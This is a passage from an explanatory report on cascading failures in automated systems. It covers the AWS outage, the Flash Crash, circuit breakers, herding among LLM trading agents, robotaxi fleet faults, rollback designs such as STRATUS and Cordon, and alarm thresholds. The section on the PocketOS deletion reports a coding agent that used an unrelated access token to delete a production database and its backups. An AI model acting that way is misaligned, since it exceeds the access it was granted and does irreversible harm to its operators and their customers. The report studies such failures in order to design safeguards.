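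Customers could reach DynamoDB again by 2:40 a.m., less than three hours after the fault. Most of the outage came afterwards, as the failure moved through services that depended on the database:

- **EC2**, which rents out virtual servers, has a manager program that must regularly renew a lease on each physical server. These renewals need DynamoDB, so leases expired during the outage. When the database came back, there were so many to renew that attempts timed out before they finished, and the retries lengthened the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. they restricted incoming work and began restarting some of the manager's machines, and by 5:28 all the leases were back.
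- **Network configuration** then fell behind, so some new servers started without a working connection.
- **Load balancers** ran health checks on these servers and got alternating failures and successes. They removed capacity and put it back, which overloaded the checking system and triggered automatic failovers that took more capacity out of service. At 9:36 a.m., engineers turned the automatic failovers off, and the healthy capacity returned.
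- **Lambda**, which runs customers' code on demand, lost some of its internal servers because failed health checks had triggered their termination.

The effects spread beyond DynamoDB's direct users. Callers to businesses that used Amazon's call-centre service got busy tones, and heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging app Signal was down for hours.

Some partitions held, so virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy, and customers who kept copies of their tables in other regions could use those copies. But the separation between regions failed in at least one place. Redshift, a data-warehouse service, relied on Northern Virginia to look up user groups, so for about an hour and a half some customers in every AWS region couldn't log in to it with their usual credentials. A diagram of the regions would probably not have shown this dependency.

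AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protection against wrong plans. Two of its other remedies are rate limits. One caps how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, much like the limit of two servers per ten minutes. The other slows incoming work according to the length of the queue. Both address the damage that followed the original fault, which they would not have prevented.

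### The Flash Crash

In the AWS outage, most of the damage spread through fixed dependencies between services. Trading programs can affect one another without such dependencies, because each reacts to prices that the others help set.

On May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which gives its joint findings with the SEC, traces the fall to a large sale of E-mini futures, contracts that track the S&P 500 index. At 2:32 p.m., an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

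High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first, then began selling them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster. The price of the E-mini fell by more than 5% in under five minutes.

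The selling program limited its rate to 9% of trading volume, but high volume no longer meant that anybody wanted to hold the contracts. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the trading records, reports an average volume of 2.4 million contracts a day for the three days before May 6. At that volume, the program would have needed about a third of a trading day to sell its 75,000 contracts. On May 6 it took about 20 minutes. A fixed number of contracts per minute, or a lowest acceptable price, would have restricted the selling even as volume rose.

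The same study concludes that the 16 high-frequency traders it identified did not cause the crash, although their trading made the price swings worse. The crash happened even though the selling program followed its instructions and the other programs responded to the market as their owners intended.

At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Its price soon steadied and began to recover. Individual shares had no such pause, and many automated traders had withdrawn from the market. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from what the shares or funds had been worth shortly before, some for a penny and some for $100,000.

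### Market halts and price bands

American exchanges now have two kinds of circuit breaker. One is a market-wide halt, which depends on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close. According to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide for investors, a fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. stops all trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the day. An earlier version of this halt existed in 2010, but the Flash Crash didn't trigger it.

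Exchanges first responded to the crash with pauses for single shares. They replaced these with *limit up-limit down* bands, as the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) recounts. The LULD Operating Committee, which runs the scheme, explains how the bands work for a large company's share at $25:

1. The reference price is the average trade over the previous five minutes, here $25.
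2. The band is 5% either side, so no trade may take place below $23.75 or above $26.25. (For most smaller companies the band is 10%.)
3. If the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell drops to $23.75, the share enters a "limit state".
4. If traders fill or cancel all the orders at that price within 15 seconds, trading continues. Otherwise, the share's main exchange pauses trading in it for five minutes.

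The band would have blocked the one-cent trades of 2010. But it moves with the price, so it limits how fast a share can fall but not how far. A share that loses 4% every five minutes can stay inside its band and still lose nearly 40% in an hour. The market-wide halt is measured from a fixed point, so it limits the size of a fall, but only for the index.

South Korea has tested a similar combination heavily in 2026. Its exchange first uses "sidecars", which briefly restrict program trading. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) describes the full halts that can follow: 20 minutes when an index falls 8%, another 20 minutes at 15%, and closure for the day at 20%. Lee's *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (2026) reports that sidecars had taken effect 43 times on the main KOSPI index by the end of July, compared with 26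 times during the 2008 financial crisis. Shares often kept falling until the full halt.

On October 15, both of Korea's main markets halted after the sidecars had taken effect (Xinhua, *S. Korean stocks plunge 8 pct, triggering consecutive circuit breakers on KOSPI*, 2026). 陈 and 孙 count this as the country's tenth halt of the year (*韩国股市暴跌 年内第十次触发熔断机制*, 2026). Another halt followed on November 6 (The Korea Herald, *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off*, 2026).

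These figures suggest a limit to what a pause can do, though prices might have fallen further or faster without the sidecars. In the Flash Crash, programs were passing the same contracts back and forth, and a five-second pause was enough to interrupt them. On October 15, foreign investors were selling Korean shares after bad news about American inflation and amid doubts about spending on AI, and a 20-minute pause could not change either.

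### Whether halts speed up selling

The expectation of a halt may even make a fall in prices worse. Investors may hurry to sell before trading stops, and their selling brings the halt closer. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derives the effect from a model of a market with and without a halt. Investors can't sell during a halt, whatever the news, so fewer of them want to be holding shares when it starts. The price has to fall to attract buyers, and it has to fall further as a halt becomes more likely. The paper also examines E-mini trading between 2013 and 2020. According to Vereckey's summary in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, prices became more volatile and trading busier as the market neared the threshold, and the rise in volatility accelerated.

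*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found a related pattern in shares with a maximum daily price. On one measure, the pull towards that maximum was six times as strong when the index was within about 3% of triggering a market-wide halt. But the estimate comes from a small group of shares during a market collapse.

The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, disagrees. Its press release *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* describes a study of the four American trading halts in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The study found that traders tended to hold back just before a halt, and that returns stabilised and selling pressure eased afterwards.

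Neither side has decisive evidence. Bad news pushes a market towards the halt threshold and also makes prices volatile, so some of the pattern in the E-mini data could have appeared without any halt. The federation studied only four halts in one month, and its members operate the circuit breakers. A review by the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy finds that any stoppage harms efficiency in most theoretical models.

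The case against setting the threshold too tight is stronger. China introduced a trading halt at 5% in January 2016. It tripped on two of its first four days, and the authorities soon abolished it. Chen recommends setting thresholds by how much a market normally moves, and looking for direct signs of disorder instead of relying on price alone. Vereckey reports that Chen found no obvious signs of malfunction before the halts of March 2020.

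The magnet effect depends on anticipation of a pause, so it matters much less for infrastructure, where servers don't send extra requests ahead of one. Trading agents might rush to sell, since the thresholds are public and a language model can easily infer that it is better to sell before the pause.

### Why limits on each agent don't limit the population

On the third day of DX Terminal Pro, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought a token called FEET within one hour. The agents could not message one another, but Barton and colleagues explain that the agents all read the same market data, and every purchase raised the volume and price momentum that later agents saw. The agents also all used the same language model.

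This hour was far from normal. Over the whole experiment, the agents averaged about 600 trades and other actions an hour across all twelve tokens. The purchases of FEET alone in that hour were more than two and a half times that number.

Barton and colleagues also count 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten agents sold the same token within ten minutes. Many of these may have been only busy periods, because if nearly all the actions were trades, the average token had about eight trades every ten minutes. The largest cascade, with 438 sales of one token and a median gap of 9.5 seconds between agents, is harder to explain that way.

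The researchers don't isolate a cause. Human speculators also rush into whatever is rising, but the shared model and similar prompts probably made the rush larger. They point out that 92.9% of trades happened in five-minute periods when agents both bought and sold the same token, so one model with different settings and instructions did not always make the same decision. However, a period counts as two-sided even if it has 500 purchases and one sale, so the figure is little help in judging how lopsided the trading was.

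Every purchase of FEET could have been within the limits of the account that made it. Suppose 150,000 customers have trading agents, roughly the number of agent accounts that Robinhood reported, and each agent may hold at most $5,000 in one company. If the same share of agents as in the FEET episode (about 45%) bought the full $5,000 of one company's stock within an hour, they would spend around $335 million, and every order would pass every gate. For a small company, $335 million could be many times a normal day's trading, and the agents that bought last would pay the highest prices.

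Real customers use different models and give different instructions, so a rush of that size is unlikely. But lowering each agent's limit wouldn't rule it out, because the total also depends on how many agents there are and how alike they are. Somebody has to add up the orders from all the agents, and DX Research Group recommends also monitoring them as a group for concentrated holdings, similar orders, message rates, and shared models or data.

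A broker could go further and pause new purchases by agents once those purchases reached, say, 10% of a share's usual volume. This would be unfair to some customers, since it would refuse their orders only because other people's agents had bought first. It also wouldn't cover agents at other brokers. An exchange sees orders from all the brokers, but it may not know which came from an AI agent, let alone which model the agent used.

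### Vehicles that share one software version

If every car in a driverless fleet runs the same version of the software, they can all make the same mistake in the same situation. Seven Waymo cars did this on one day in May, when they drove into closed freeway lanes. Human drivers make mistakes often, but one driver misreading a road sign doesn't cause thousands of others to misread it.

The average number of errors doesn't show whether they will happen all at once. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 0.1% chance of a serious error on any day. If the errors are independent, the company can expect about one a day, and ten in one day would be extremely unlikely. If the errors all have the same cause, no car has one on 999 days out of 1,000, and every car has one on the remaining day. The average is the same in both cases, but no emergency service could cope with 1,000 serious errors in one day.

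Staged rollout helps, but a small first stage can take weeks to reveal a rare driving fault. In a fleet of 4,000 cars, a 1% stage is 40 cars. If each car drives 12 hours a day and a fault occurs once per 10,000 hours of driving, those 40 cars would take about three weeks on average to encounter it once. The full fleet would encounter it nearly five times a day. Waymo's school-bus fault was also slow to surface, with the first police citation coming about five weeks after the first affected software release.

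Keeping the 40 cars in one city confines errors to that city and makes it easier to respond to problems, but a trial in Phoenix won't show how the update performs on San Francisco's hills and in its fog. A company could begin in one city and then add a few cars in each of the others before it updates the rest.

An advantage of shared software is that one repair reaches every car. But a repair is also an update that needs testing, so the company must choose between leaving a known fault on the road longer and releasing a barely tested fix. Narrowing the operating domain, as Waymo did by keeping its cars off freeways, gives the company time to test the repair.

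Besides driving software, cars share resources such as maps and the remote staff who handle their requests for help. Suppose a storm causes 300 cars to request help at once, 50 people are on duty, and each request takes two minutes to resolve. The last car waits 12 minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction. If waiting cars repeat their requests, the queue can grow much as EC2's did.

A circuit breaker for the fleet could take every car off freeways as soon as two had entered closed lanes on the same day. It would respond to a shared fault before anyone had found the cause. But a car that fails to recognise a closure won't report entering it, so the count would have to include reports from road crews, the police or staff who review the cars' recordings.

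## Undoing actions and repairing their consequences

Taking a fleet off the freeway or pausing a market prevents further errors but does not correct earlier ones. How much anyone can repair depends on action reversibility (undoing the change) and consequence reversibility (undoing the harm).

Undoing an action doesn't always repair its consequences. Suppose an infrastructure agent changes a network setting and cuts off a hospital's booking website, and an engineer restores the setting forty minutes later. The change has been reversed, but a patient who gave up trying to book may have gone without an appointment. Similarly, a robotaxi company can reinstall last week's software in minutes, but that doesn't help a cyclist whom this week's software has already hit. In trading, the action often can't be undone but its consequences can be repaired. If an agent buys the wrong company's shares, its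 owner usually can't erase the purchase but can sell the shares, and if the price has barely moved, the owner loses only a few dollars.

A company that describes its agent's actions as reversible may therefore be saying very little about the harm they can do.

### Four ways to undo an action

*Staging* holds a change back until it has passed a check. The agent works on a private copy of the files or settings, a program or a person checks the copy, and the system then either puts it into use or discards it. Discarding the copy undoes everything, since nothing outside it has changed. However, staging doesn't show how the change behaves in real use. A staged rollout is different, because it makes a real change to a few machines.

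Before the agent acts, the system saves a *snapshot*, which is a copy of its current state. If the action goes wrong, the system stops accepting new data, replaces its current state with the snapshot, and restarts. Nobody has to work out what the agent did, but restoring the snapshot also erases any changes others have made since it was saved.

An *inverse operation* reverses only the agent's own change. The system records the old value, lets the agent act, and issues the opposite command if necessary. If the agent added two servers, the inverse removes two. The system needs the record because the obvious opposite may not cancel the change. For example, raising a price by 10% and then lowering it by 10% leaves it at 99% of the original.

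A *compensating action* offsets something that nobody can erase, as a refund offsets a payment. For jobs with several such steps, engineers use the *saga* pattern, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987:

1. Split the job into steps and write a compensating action for each.
2. Run the steps in order and record each one that finishes.
3. If a step fails, run the compensating actions for the finished steps, starting with the most recent.

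When a step fails, a saga leaves things in an acceptable state, which may not be the original one. For example, a travel agent that has booked a flight and a hotel but can't find a rental car would cancel the hotel and then the flight. The airline may keep a fee, and another passenger may have missed the last seat while the booking stood.

### A change that needs all four

Suppose an agent changes how an online shop charges for delivery. It writes the new code in a private copy and discards two drafts that fail their tests. At 10:00 it takes a snapshot of the order database, converts the database to a new format, adds two servers and switches to the new code. The tests have missed a mistake, and the shop now charges $15 for delivery instead of $5. By 10:25, when a monitor detects the problem, 120 customers have each paid $10 too much. (The case is invented.)

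| What the agent did | How to undo it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote two faulty drafts | Staging: discard them | Nothing |
| Switched to the new code and added two servers | Inverse operation: switch back and remove two servers | Customers who are paying at that moment may get an error |
| Converted the database | Snapshot: restore the copy from 10:00 | The 120 orders placed since then disappear |
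| Took 120 overpayments | Compensation: refund $10 to each customer | A customer whose account went overdrawn may still owe the bank a fee |

If the agent restores the snapshot before it sends the refunds, it deletes the list of people who are owed one. It therefore has to copy the 120 orders somewhere else first, then restore the snapshot and re-enter the orders in the old format.

Entering the orders again creates another risk, because the shop's software may treat them as new and charge the customers twice. Payment companies guard against this with *idempotency keys*, unique labels that let them recognise a repeated request and ignore it. An LLM agent can accidentally defeat this protection. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, describes how an agent restored to an earlier point tends to write its requests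 slightly differently the next time. The recipient then treats them as new and may repeat a payment. A safer system replays the recorded requests instead of letting the agent rewrite them.

Even a perfect repair can't compensate the shoppers who saw a $15 delivery fee and left, because they placed no order and the shop has no record of who they are.

### STRATUS and the rule against making things worse

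*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which separate LLM agents detect faults in cloud services, diagnose them, attempt repairs and undo the repairs that fail. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access.

Their rule, *transactional no-regression*, relies on a severity score, which is a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. It works as follows:

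1. The repair agent records the system's state and its severity score.
2. It carries out a plan of at most 20 commands.
3. It calculates the score again. If the score is no higher than before, the changes stand.
4. If the score is higher, or the system has crashed, the undo agent restores the recorded state, and the repair agent can try a different plan.

In one example, moving work off a faulty machine raises the score from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9, so the change stays in place. In another, installing a bad piece of software raises the score from 15 to 24 and then 30, so the undo agent brings it back to 15.

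To make this possible, STRATUS records each of the agent's changes, along with the earlier state of whatever it affected, and undoes the most recent changes first. This suits platforms such as Kubernetes, widely used software for running cloud services, which store a description of how the system should look and keep adjusting the system to match, so restoring the old description is often enough to undo a change. STRATUS rejects commands that it can't undo or replaces them with safer ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

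The guarantee is that the severity score after an attempt is never higher than when the agents first detected the fault. It depends on three assumptions: only one agent changes the system at a time, undoing restores the recorded state exactly, and each attempt has a limited number of commands. Under these assumptions the proof is short, because each attempt either leaves the system no worse than before or is undone. Exact undo is by far the hardest assumption to meet. Chen, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to achieve for data inside applications and for interactions with outside systems, and that their rules may miss some destructive commands.

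The guarantee also doesn't cover harm that occurs before an action is undone. The score is 15 before the failed installation and 15 after it is undone, but the service's users experience the problems that raise it to 30 in between. The score also covers only what the company measures. Deleting an archive that nobody is currently using might trigger no alert, and switching off an alert would lower the score.

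With OpenAI's GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, a set of simulated cloud faults, compared with 6 for the next best agent. The researchers then removed parts of the system to see which ones made the difference:

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved, out of 13 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 | 1.2 minutes |
| Several attempts, without undoing failed ones | 3 | 20.4 minutes |
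| Several attempts, undoing failed ones | 9 | 13.5 minutes |

Retrying hardly helped unless the system cleaned up after the failed attempt, presumably because each bad repair made the next one harder. Thirteen problems is a small sample, but the difference between three and nine is large. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model would probably need fewer attempts, but it would still need a way to undo the failed ones.

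The results on a second benchmark, ITBench, are weaker evidence. STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems there, eight of them by restarting the failed components, which worked because the simulated faults disappeared on restart. In a real data centre, a wrong setting or a broken disk would remain after a restart. AIOpsLab's test of success is also weak. According to *Incident-Arena* (2026), a newer benchmark for incident response, AIOpsLab passes a repair if every service is up afterwards, so a repair could pass even if it lost customers' data. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, finds that the evidence for rollback and similar practices in agent applications comes mainly from code repositories and test set-ups.

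### Cordon and changes that wait for approval

STRATUS changes the live system and undoes what fails. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, instead hold an agent's changes back until its whole task has passed a check. Their software sits between the agent and its tools:

1. When the agent writes or deletes a file, Cordon makes the change in a shadow copy that only the agent can see.
2. When the agent tries to send a message or call an outside service, Cordon puts the request in an outbox.
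3. Cordon records which earlier results the agent used to produce each file and message.
4. It then checks everything together. If the task passes, Cordon moves the files into place and releases the requests. If not, it discards both.

Checking the whole task can catch problems that no single step reveals. For example, an agent investigating an outage might read logs that contain a secret key, summarise them, and prepare a message to the engineers on call. Each step is reasonable, but the message could leak the key.

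The researchers tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a forbidden action. Without protection, the agent carried out all 45 actions. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed these workflows around the risks Cordon addresses, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. When a reviewer approved every risky action, Cordon lengthened the average task from about 26 seconds to 31, including the wait for approval.

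The rollback test of Cordon consisted of 15 trials covering five scripted types of agent failure. Cordon rolled back in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the interrupted task could continue every time. The most thorough method tested with Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, took a median of 21.74 milliseconds. It succeeded in 12 trials and failed in the other three because it didn't restore changed file permissions. A simpler Git restore left a median of 73 differences, and no task could continue.

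Cordon rolls back quickly because it only has to discard a copy. The 4.17 milliseconds exclude preparing that copy, and the full cycle of failing, rolling back and checking took a median of 179 milliseconds, longer than with Git. A script, not a language model, played the agent in the trials, which tested recovering local files but not recalling a payment, a message or an order. Cordon can cancel these while they wait in the outbox, but after it releases them, it can only keep records to help someone compensate for them. It can't roll back changes made by tools whose effects it can't observe.

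An outbox is useful only if the agent can finish its task without a reply. A trading agent needs to know whether its order went through before it decides what to do next, and an order in an outbox never reaches the market.

### How rare rollback is

Ding and colleagues looked for rollback in 435 works, mostly research papers on agents that keep memories, permissions or other records between tasks. Only 27 (about 6%) had a rollback mechanism, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. Because the researchers had searched specifically for work on recovery, a less targeted search would probably have found an even smaller share.

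The count of 27 works covering rollback is uncertain. When a second person classified a sample of the works, the two classifiers agreed on only 11 of the 19 that either had marked as covering rollback. The 27 also include papers that only restore an agent's memory, which is much easier than reversing a payment. A survey of research also can't show how many commercial products have an undo function. But even if the true number were 60, rollback would still be rare compared with retrieval.

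### When several agents change the same system

Suppose agent A changes a database's address at 10:00, and the new address is wrong. At 10:02, agent B reads that address and sets up a server that uses it. At 10:03, agent C fixes an unrelated security setting. When an engineer discovers A's mistake at 10:10, restoring a snapshot from 9:59 would also remove C's fix. Reversing only A's change would leave B's server with the wrong address. The right repair undoes A's and B's changes and keeps C's, but to make it, the engineer has to know what each agent read as well as what it wrote.

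In *Tracking State Footprints*, Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027) call this record an agent's *footprint* and argue that the software coordinating the agents should keep it. Today's coordinating software mostly tracks the order in which tasks run. In one of their experiments, agents removed an outdated feature from a large programming project. Running some tasks in parallel cut the time by about 40% compared with running them one at a time, but agents overwrote one another's work or relied on code that another agent had deleted. After the planning model revised the plan in response to these failures, the agents succeeded and still finished 1.23 times as fast as when the tasks ran one at a time.

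The experiments tested how to prevent conflicts, but the plan for undoing them is still a proposal. Each task would pass an identifier to every system it uses, so that those systems could reverse the task's changes together. Outside services would also have to state which operations they can reverse and how. Most of these services were built for people, who send fewer requests than AI systems do and cancel fewer of them.

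Even after an engineer corrects the address everywhere else, B may still have the wrong one in its context, the text it is working from, and use it again. Mraz and colleagues therefore argue that a conflict should invalidate both the bad data and every decision based on it.

STRATUS avoids these conflicts by letting only one of its agents make changes at a time. That is sensible for a small group of agents repairing one service, but if a company had hundreds of agents, they would have to wait in a queue. This rule also doesn't stop customers and engineers from changing the system while an agent is working.

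### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. Press reports conflict on whether the data was permanently lost, probably because the founder's account spread before the data was recovered.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During routine work in the test environment, the agent ran into a problem with its credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent a single deletion request, and the whole thing took nine seconds. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token gave access to much more. Amazon blamed similarly excessive permissions for the Kiro incident. The volume held the production data,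 and Railway kept the volume's backups with it, so they were deleted too. PocketOS's newest other copy was three months old.

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the company also kept its own disaster backups and used them to restore the data. He said the agent had used an older interface that deleted volumes immediately, without the delay Railway had built in elsewhere. Railway then added the delay to that interface.

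The deletion was reversible only because the provider had copies that neither the agent nor PocketOS could reach. Its consequences were harder to undo. Until the data came back, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings, and Crane described reconstructing the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

A backup that shares an account with the original protects against a failed disk, but not against an agent that can delete both with one request. To count as a safeguard, a backup needs separate credentials that the agent can't obtain, and preferably a waiting period before anyone can delete it. The company also has to practise restoring it, since an untested backup may be incomplete. Delayed deletion, a form of staging, would have made this incident minor.

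Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in 2025 making rollback part of a shared infrastructure for AI agents, outside the agents themselves. The PocketOS case is a good argument for this, since only the provider had a working undo. An agent's owner also can't reverse an entry in a bank's or an exchange's records, so those institutions would have to take part.

### Cancelling orders and voiding trades

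A trader can cancel only the part of an order that is still unfilled when the cancellation arrives. If other traders fill 200 shares of a 300-share order before an agent's cancellation arrives, the agent can cancel only the remaining 100.

An executed trade usually stands, but American exchanges can void a *clearly erroneous* trade, one whose price was far from the market's. A trader normally has 30 minutes to ask for a review, and the exchange compares the trade's price with a reference price, usually that of the last sale before it. Under the traditional guidelines for regular hours, the two had to differ by at least 10% for shares up to $25, 5% for shares above $25 and up to $50, and 3% for more expensive ones. Price bands now prevent most such trades during the day, so exchanges mainly need the rule when the bands don't apply.

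After the Flash Crash, exchanges cancelled the trades at the most extreme prices. But cancelling a trade can hurt the other party. Suppose someone buys 100 shares at $10 during a crash and sells them an hour later at $38. If the exchange voids only the purchase, they have sold 100 shares they never owned. If the price is now $40, buying those shares costs $4,000. They received only $3,800, so they lose $200 because of someone else's mistake.

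The rule also covers only wrong prices. A trader who buys the wrong company's shares, or far too many shares, at the market price has made a valid trade. After Knight Capital's mistaken trades in 2012, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled only those in six stocks whose prices had moved by 30% or more. Knight had to close its remaining positions at a loss.

Closing a position means trading in the opposite direction at whatever price is available. Suppose an agent mistakenly buys 1,000 shares at $20.05 when the highest price buyers are offering is $19.95. Selling them all at $19.95 loses 10 cents a share, or $100. If buyers want only 400 shares at that price and the other 600 sell for $19.85, the loss is $160. If the market also falls by 40 cents before anyone notices the mistake, the loss is $560. The owner would have avoided the extra $400 loss by closing the position immediately, so detecting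 the mistake quickly matters more than selling cleverly.

Waiting for the price to recover is a new bet on the share. If a company lets its agent make such bets after every mistake, it no longer has a limit on how much a mistake can cost.

### Software that can go back and collisions that can't

A company that owns its robotaxis can restore an older version of the software on the whole fleet. The PocketOS advice applies here too, so the company should keep that version where a faulty update can't damage it. But reverting also brings back the older version's faults. If an update fixed a dangerous problem with cyclists and introduced a new one with traffic cones, the company may do better to keep the update and stop driving near roadworks until it fixes the new problem.

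A collision can't be reversed. After a car hits someone, the only remedies are emergency care and compensation. Compensation doesn't undo an injury, but it is important, and the law on it is part of the case for any autonomous fleet.

In the loss model, the unrecoverable share of a death is 100%, however good the company's repair systems are, so the case for driverless cars has to rest on prevention. The company can reduce the loss only by driving less, making fewer errors, or making each error less severe. Lower speed helps with the last two. A car at 10 metres per second has a quarter of the kinetic energy it has at 20, and its software has more time to correct a mistake before the car reaches anyone. Slowing down near a possible construction zone, as Waymo's cars did after the June update, therefore does more for safety than any form of rollback.

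### Whether easy reversal makes people careless

Critics have long argued that safety nets encourage people to take more risks, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. A team that can undo any change in seconds may test less, give its agent more access, or stop asking why so many changes need undoing.

In the earlier example of an infrastructure agent, five ordinary errors a month cost the company $500 that it couldn't recover. If better rollback halved the unrecoverable share, the monthly loss would fall to $250. But if the team then became careless and errors rose to twelve a month, the loss would be $600, more than before the rollback improved.

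Rollback could also increase losses from rare, irreversible errors. It doesn't reduce the same agent's small chance of deleting a database along with its backups, which had an expected cost of $50,000 a month. If rollback gives the company enough confidence to let the agent take twice as many actions, that expected cost doubles to $100,000 a month.

There is little direct evidence of how strongly this affects people who supervise AI agents. The effect could also be the opposite, since an engineer who can easily reverse a change may do so at the first sign of trouble instead of waiting to be sure. Giving up rollback to keep people careful would usually do more harm than good, because even careful people make mistakes.

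People should relax their oversight of an agent only where the consequences of its actions can be reversed, as well as the actions themselves. An agent that rearranges files in a test environment can reasonably try things and undo them. One that sends payments or deletes customer data needs the same checks beforehand as it would without an undo function. Companies should also count each rollback as an error, even if no customer noticed. Otherwise a system like STRATUS, whose first repairs usually failed, would look far more reliable than it is.

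## Detecting trouble and stopping safely

Nobody can undo a mistake before noticing it, and the system may keep repeating the mistake until it stops. The response to a fault has four stages: detecting it, deciding what to do, stopping or restricting the system, and returning it to service. The table gives rough times for each stage, though these vary considerably between firms.

| Stage | Trading | Infrastructure | Driving |
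|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Milliseconds for a breached limit; weeks for a bad strategy | About 30 seconds for a dead server; days for a slow memory leak | Tenths of a second for an obstacle or collision |
| Decision | Milliseconds for a rule; minutes or hours for a person | Seconds for a rule; up to an hour or more for engineers who have to find the cause | Tenths of a second for the car; seconds for remote staff |
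| Stopping | Under a second to cancel orders; minutes to days to sell holdings | Seconds to block new commands; minutes or more to finish or undo a change | Two or three seconds to brake from city speed; longer to leave the road |
| Recovery | Hours | Hours | Minutes if the car can drive on; an hour or more if somebody has to fetch it |

A company can easily speed up the wrong stage of its response. Suppose a faulty trading agent loses $200 a minute, and staff take 10 minutes to detect the problem, 15 to decide to stop the agent and 1 to stop it. The agent loses $5,200. Halving the stopping time would save $100, while halving the decision time would save $1,500. A fast off-switch is also of little use if nobody decides to use it. Knight Capital's staff received 97 warning emails before the market opened and did not act on them.

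### Where to set the alarm

Most alarms compare a measurement with a threshold. A low threshold catches more faults but also goes off more often when nothing is wrong.

Suppose an infrastructure agent makes 1,000 changes a month, of which 10 are faulty. After each change, a monitor measures the share of customers' requests that fail, and an alarm stops the agent if the share exceeds the threshold. A missed fault costs the company $2,000, and a false alarm costs $50 in lost work. (These figures are invented.)

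| Threshold | Faults missed | False alarms | Monthly cost | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 99 | $6,950 | 8% |
| 2% | 2 | 20 | $5,000 | 29% |
| 5% | 5 | 1 | $10,050 | 83% |

The 2% threshold is cheapest here, but that depends on the costs of missed faults and false alarms. If a missed fault costs $10,000, the 1% threshold is the cheapest of the three. If stopping the agent does some harm of its own and a false alarm costs $500, the 5% threshold is cheapest.

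The last column matters when a person has to respond to the alarms. At the 1% threshold, 11 out of 12 alarms are false, and an engineer may start dismissing them, as users of coding agents click through permission prompts. One remedy is to use two thresholds. Crossing the lower one triggers a minor response, such as a ten-minute pause in new changes, and only crossing the higher one stops the agent and wakes an engineer.

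Another remedy is to wait for several bad readings in a row. If a healthy server misses 1% of its tests by chance, and the monitor tests it every ten seconds, acting on every miss would cause about 86 false alarms per server per day. Three consecutive misses would happen by chance only about once every four months per server, and waiting for them would delay the response to a real failure by just 20 seconds. The four-month figure assumes that misses are independent. A network fault can make every healthy server miss every test, and waiting for three misses would not prevent those false alarms.

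Some faults produce no bad reading. AllPath's stop-losses were unarmed for days while every screen looked normal. Erman, Francini and Papadis (2026) argue in *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* that failures of AI agents often show up as missing records, such as a change to an outside system that nobody can trace to an authorisation. Their design for agents that manage telecommunications networks includes a program that checks whether each action left the records it should have. The paper gives a plan for validating the design but no test results, though the principle is sound. A simple version would raise an alarm whenever a live trading strategy has no armed stop-loss.

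Frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). This is a good reason not to rely on a single kind of alarm for an LLM agent.

### Why stopping carries risks

Switching off a program that only reads logs is usually a safe response to an alarm. But switching off a system in the middle of a task leaves the task unfinished, so each domain needs a *safe fallback state*, a condition the system can enter when it can't continue safely.

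| Domain | What a sudden halt can leave behind | Safe fallback state |
|---|---|---|
| Trading | Shares that can still lose value, and orders that can still fill | No unfilled orders that add risk, holdings within a set limit, and a way to reduce them |
| Infrastructure | A half-finished change, such as a database with only some records in the new format | The last configuration known to work, with no change in progress and every access check still on |
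| Driving | A car standing in a traffic lane | The car stopped where it neither endangers people nor blocks the road |

Under SAE's standard, a Level 4 car has to reach a *minimal risk condition* without human help. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the standard asks only for a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, this needn't be the least risky condition available.

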